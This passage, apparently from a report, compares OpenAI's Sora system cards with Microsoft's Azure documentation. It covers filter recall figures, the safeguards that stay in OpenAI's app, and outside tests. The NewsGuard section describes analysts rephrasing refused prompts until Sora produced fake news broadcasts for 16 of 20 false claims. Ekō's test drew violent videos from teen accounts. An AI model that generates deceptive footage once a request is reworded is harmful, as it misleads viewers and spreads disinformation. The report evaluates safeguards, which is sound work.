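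The counts also show that OpenAI swapped the accuracies for realistic and fictitious adults. The overall results don't change, but a customer who relied on the printed figure would expect the classifier to mistake fewer than 1% of adults in photographs for children, when it actually mistook 2.6%.

Of the 366 images that the classifier wrongly flagged, 323 were drawings of fictitious children. Without those, the classifier's precision would have been about 97%. An animation studio would therefore have had much more trouble with it than an agency working with photographs of adults. OpenAI adds that age-prediction models can underestimate the age of people from some racial groups, but it doesn't report its own results by race.

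### Tests of Sora 2

OpenAI published the Sora 2 card on 30 September 2025, the day it launched the model. The newer card is shorter and doesn't give the number of testers, countries or generations. It does cover more kinds of harm, using one method for all of them:

1. OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from red teaming and sorted them by use and by the policy they concerned.
2. It ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the model, a term that usually means a version without training to refuse harmful requests.
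3. It graded the resulting videos and turned them into an automated test.
4. It ran its production filters on the video frames, captions and audio transcripts to see what they would block.

The results use two measures. `not_unsafe` is recall, the share of unsafe videos that the filters blocked, and `not_overrefuse` is the share of harmless videos that they let through.

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
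|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Nudity and sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Nudity and sexual content, without a real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

OpenAI's filters performed worst on violence, missing about one unsafe video in twenty. For self-harm, they missed almost nothing but blocked more than one harmless video in twenty, which could affect a charity making a film about suicide prevention.

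These figures cover only the check on finished videos. OpenAI also blocks prompts, so fewer unsafe videos should get through the whole system than through this check alone.

Readers could mistake the second measure for precision, the share of blocked clips that actually break a rule. Suppose a service generates 10,000 clips and 100 of them break the rule on violence. At OpenAI's rates, the filters would block 95 of those 100, but also 297 (3%) of the other 9,900. Only about a quarter of the blocked clips would have broken the rule. The filters would wrongly block fewer clips than in this example if OpenAI deliberately chose borderline videos for its harmless test examples, but it doesn't describe how it chose them.

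Readers also can't tell from the two cards whether OpenAI's filters improved. The 2024 figure for nudity falls between the two figures for Sora 2, but OpenAI used different material for the 2024 and Sora 2 tests. OpenAI gives no new result for the under-18 classifier or for deceptive election content, and no sample size for any category.

### The two accounts, item by item

| Item | OpenAI | Microsoft |
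|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public, licensed and specially made data, filtered before training | Blank field for the first Sora, no field for Sora 2 |
| Testing | Outside red teaming of both models | Blank field for the first Sora, no field for Sora 2 |
| Filter performance | Figures for both models | No figures |
| Limits | Ways the safeguards can fail, little on visual mistakes | Typical visual mistakes, frame sizes and lengths |
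| Prohibited uses | Lists of forbidden uses in both cards | Blank field for the first Sora, content restrictions for Sora 2, a general code of conduct |

A customer worried about copyright learns little more about training data from OpenAI's system cards than from Microsoft's catalogue, where the field is blank. Neither card lists the datasets. In the first, OpenAI names Shutterstock and Pond5, two suppliers of stock media, as an example of its partnerships, but it names no partner in the second.

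Microsoft describes the model's errors better than OpenAI does. In one sentence, it warns that the model can get physics, cause and effect, and left and right wrong. OpenAI's cards include no such warning, and the Sora 2 card mentions physics only as an improvement. Microsoft's warning may be more useful than the filter results to a company making instructional videos.

Microsoft and OpenAI took much the same position on misleading footage, but OpenAI gave its reasons. Microsoft wrote only that Sora could generate realistic war-like scenes. OpenAI explained that a protest scene can belong in a film but becomes disinformation if someone presents it as a current event. It concluded that preventing every such video is neither practical nor advisable.

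OpenAI's usage rules forbid things people might do with a video, such as defrauding or harassing someone or using a person's likeness without permission, whereas Microsoft's four restrictions on Sora 2 concern what the service will generate. A clip of an invented bank employee asking viewers for their passwords might break none of the four and still be used for fraud. Microsoft's rules on conduct are in the code that it applies to all its AI services.

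### Safeguards that stayed in OpenAI's app

Many of the safeguards in OpenAI's cards were features of its own app and website. OpenAI limited the first Sora to adults, filtered the public feed, let users report videos and penalised people who broke the rules. For Sora 2, it added parental controls and a system for people to consent to the use of their faces. In its later safety post, OpenAI also described limits on how long teenagers could scroll and a ban on adults starting conversations with them.

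A model that developers reach through an API would not come with these safeguards, so a company that built a public video app on Azure had to supply its own age check, report button and moderators. OpenAI's promises to put C2PA metadata and visible watermarks on Sora 2 videos also cover only what it calls its first-party products.

OpenAI's filtering of the training data still affects Sora in Azure because it changed what the model learned. It is less clear what happened to the safeguards that run alongside the model: classifiers, lists of blocked words, software that rewrites prompts to remove public figures' names, and a separate AI model that OpenAI trained to check finished videos against its policies. Microsoft could have used OpenAI's versions, replaced them with its own filters, or run both.

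Microsoft distinguishes "built-in" protections from "Azure-specific safeguards" on its Sora 2 page, but does not list the built-in ones or say who runs them. The Azure version probably includes some of OpenAI's checks, since Microsoft's four restrictions match OpenAI's rules and Azure's standard filters would not enforce all four.

OpenAI writes that it scans inputs and outputs for child sexual abuse material, including those of business and developer customers, unless they meet strict criteria for an exemption. It doesn't specify whether these customers include those who buy the model through Microsoft.

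### Whether OpenAI's cards can fill the gap

Microsoft had some reason to keep its account short. OpenAI trained and tested the model, and its system cards are public. Microsoft's general Transparency Note already refers readers to OpenAI's cards for o1, GPT-5, GPT-4o and several other models. Copying OpenAI's results into Azure's documentation would also have given Microsoft more text to keep up to date, and it had already left the first Sora's frame sizes on the page for Sora 2.

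But Microsoft's safety passages on Sora don't mention either card, and the cards describe a different product. The 2024 card covers a service for adults on OpenAI's website, whereas malpande advertised the Azure version as "uniquely available as an API", so customers could build it into their own software. The testers' 15,000 generations came from OpenAI's product.

The mismatch is similar for Sora 2. OpenAI wrote its system card before it offered the model to developers, and both of Azure's versions are dated later. OpenAI did not support video-to-video generation at launch, but Azure customers could remix a clip they had already made. This difference matters because testers found that editing was one of the first Sora's weak points.

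OpenAI's percentages measure how well OpenAI's own filters perform. If Microsoft replaced some of those filters, or a customer changed Azure's severity settings, the 95.10% rate for violence no longer applies, and the rate on Azure could be better or worse.

The cards are more useful as a plan for testing. A customer could write harmful and harmless prompts for each of OpenAI's six categories and record both measures on its own deployment. It would need a fairly large number of prompts, because even if none of 100 harmful prompts got through, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. The customer would also be wise to tell Microsoft before testing, since abuse monitoring is designed to detect bursts of harmful prompts.

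### Reactions and outside tests

Microsoft's documents on Sora have attracted almost no comment, and no outside review of them has surfaced. Launch coverage such as C# Corner's *Microsoft Brings OpenAI’s Sora 2 to Azure AI Foundry* largely restates the company's announcement. Apart from the request for image input, the only comment under malpande's launch post asked whether companies could get an exemption for their own copyrighted material, because image models had refused to create branding for the commenter's products. Later complaints were mostly about access and the retirement date.

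OpenAI's app received far more scrutiny. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, tested whether Sora 2 would make fake news footage. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) report in *OpenAI’s Sora* that two analysts took the 20 most recent false claims in NewsGuard's database, leaving out six about named public officials because Sora was supposed to refuse those. The analysts entered each claim as a plain statement and, if Sora refused, rephrased the prompt up to twice.

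Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20 claims, including all five that came from Russian influence operations. Most looked like news broadcasts. In one, a supposed Coca-Cola spokesperson announced that the company, which was not a Super Bowl sponsor, was dropping its sponsorship of the event.

The success rate per attempt was lower than the 80% success rate per claim. Sora accepted 11 claims on the first try and five more after rephrasing. If the analysts used all three tries on each of the four claims that Sora kept refusing, they made 33 to 38 attempts, of which 42% to 48% succeeded. That rate is still high, given that they spent only minutes on each claim.

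OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told NewsGuard that the company's policies forbid misleading people and that it acts on misuse it detects. Felix also repeated OpenAI's promises about provenance, but did not answer a question about how easily people can remove the watermark. OpenAI gave a similar answer in December, when the Business & Human Rights Centre asked about deceptive videos. It added that many tools produce such videos, so the problem needs an industry-wide effort. That is true, but it doesn't explain why Sora accepted the prompts.

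NewsGuard used OpenAI's app, with OpenAI's filters, so its result is not a failure rate for Azure. The test is still relevant because the analysts left out public officials and so tested invented people in invented events, which a ban on real people does not cover. A video of an imaginary newsreader presenting a false story breaks none of Microsoft's four restrictions, and Azure's main filters don't check whether a story is true. Azure would probably have allowed many of the same videos, but nobody seems to have tested this.

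The campaign group Ekō tested the app's protections for teenagers. According to Futurism's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Letting Teens Generate Videos of School Shootings*, Ekō's researchers opened four accounts registered to boys and girls aged 13 and 14 and used simple prompts. Ekō's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) reports 22 harmful videos, including school shootings, drug use and content suggesting self-harm. The app also recommended antisemitic and racist videos to the accounts within minutes of sign-up.

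Ekō's announcement doesn't give how many prompts Sora refused, so the 22 videos can't show how often the safeguards failed. A polemical flyingpenguin blog post, *OpenAI Sora 2*, puts the success rate in Ekō's report at 61%, which would fit 22 videos from 36 attempts. Neither Ekō's announcement nor Futurism's article includes a reply from OpenAI.

Much of this test does not apply to Azure, which had no teenage accounts and no feed. Microsoft's written under-18 rule for Sora 2 was also stricter, and Ekō did not test it. Ekō also writes that some videos showed Black boys as armed or aggressive when the prompt did not mention race. This finding is more likely to apply to Azure, because such a stereotype probably comes from the model itself, and filters for violence or hate may not catch it.

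Other critics concentrated on OpenAI. Common Sense Media, which rates media for families, gave Sora 2 its "Unacceptable Risk" rating. The ADL, a US organisation that fights antisemitism, tested four video generators, including the first Sora, and all four produced videos promoting violent content or rhetoric. J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw Sora 2, which Microsoft had by then been selling for almost a month. In an interview quoted in Fortune (2025), Branch argued that people remember the first video they see of an event, and that women faced harassment from fetish videos that OpenAI's block on nudity did not catch.
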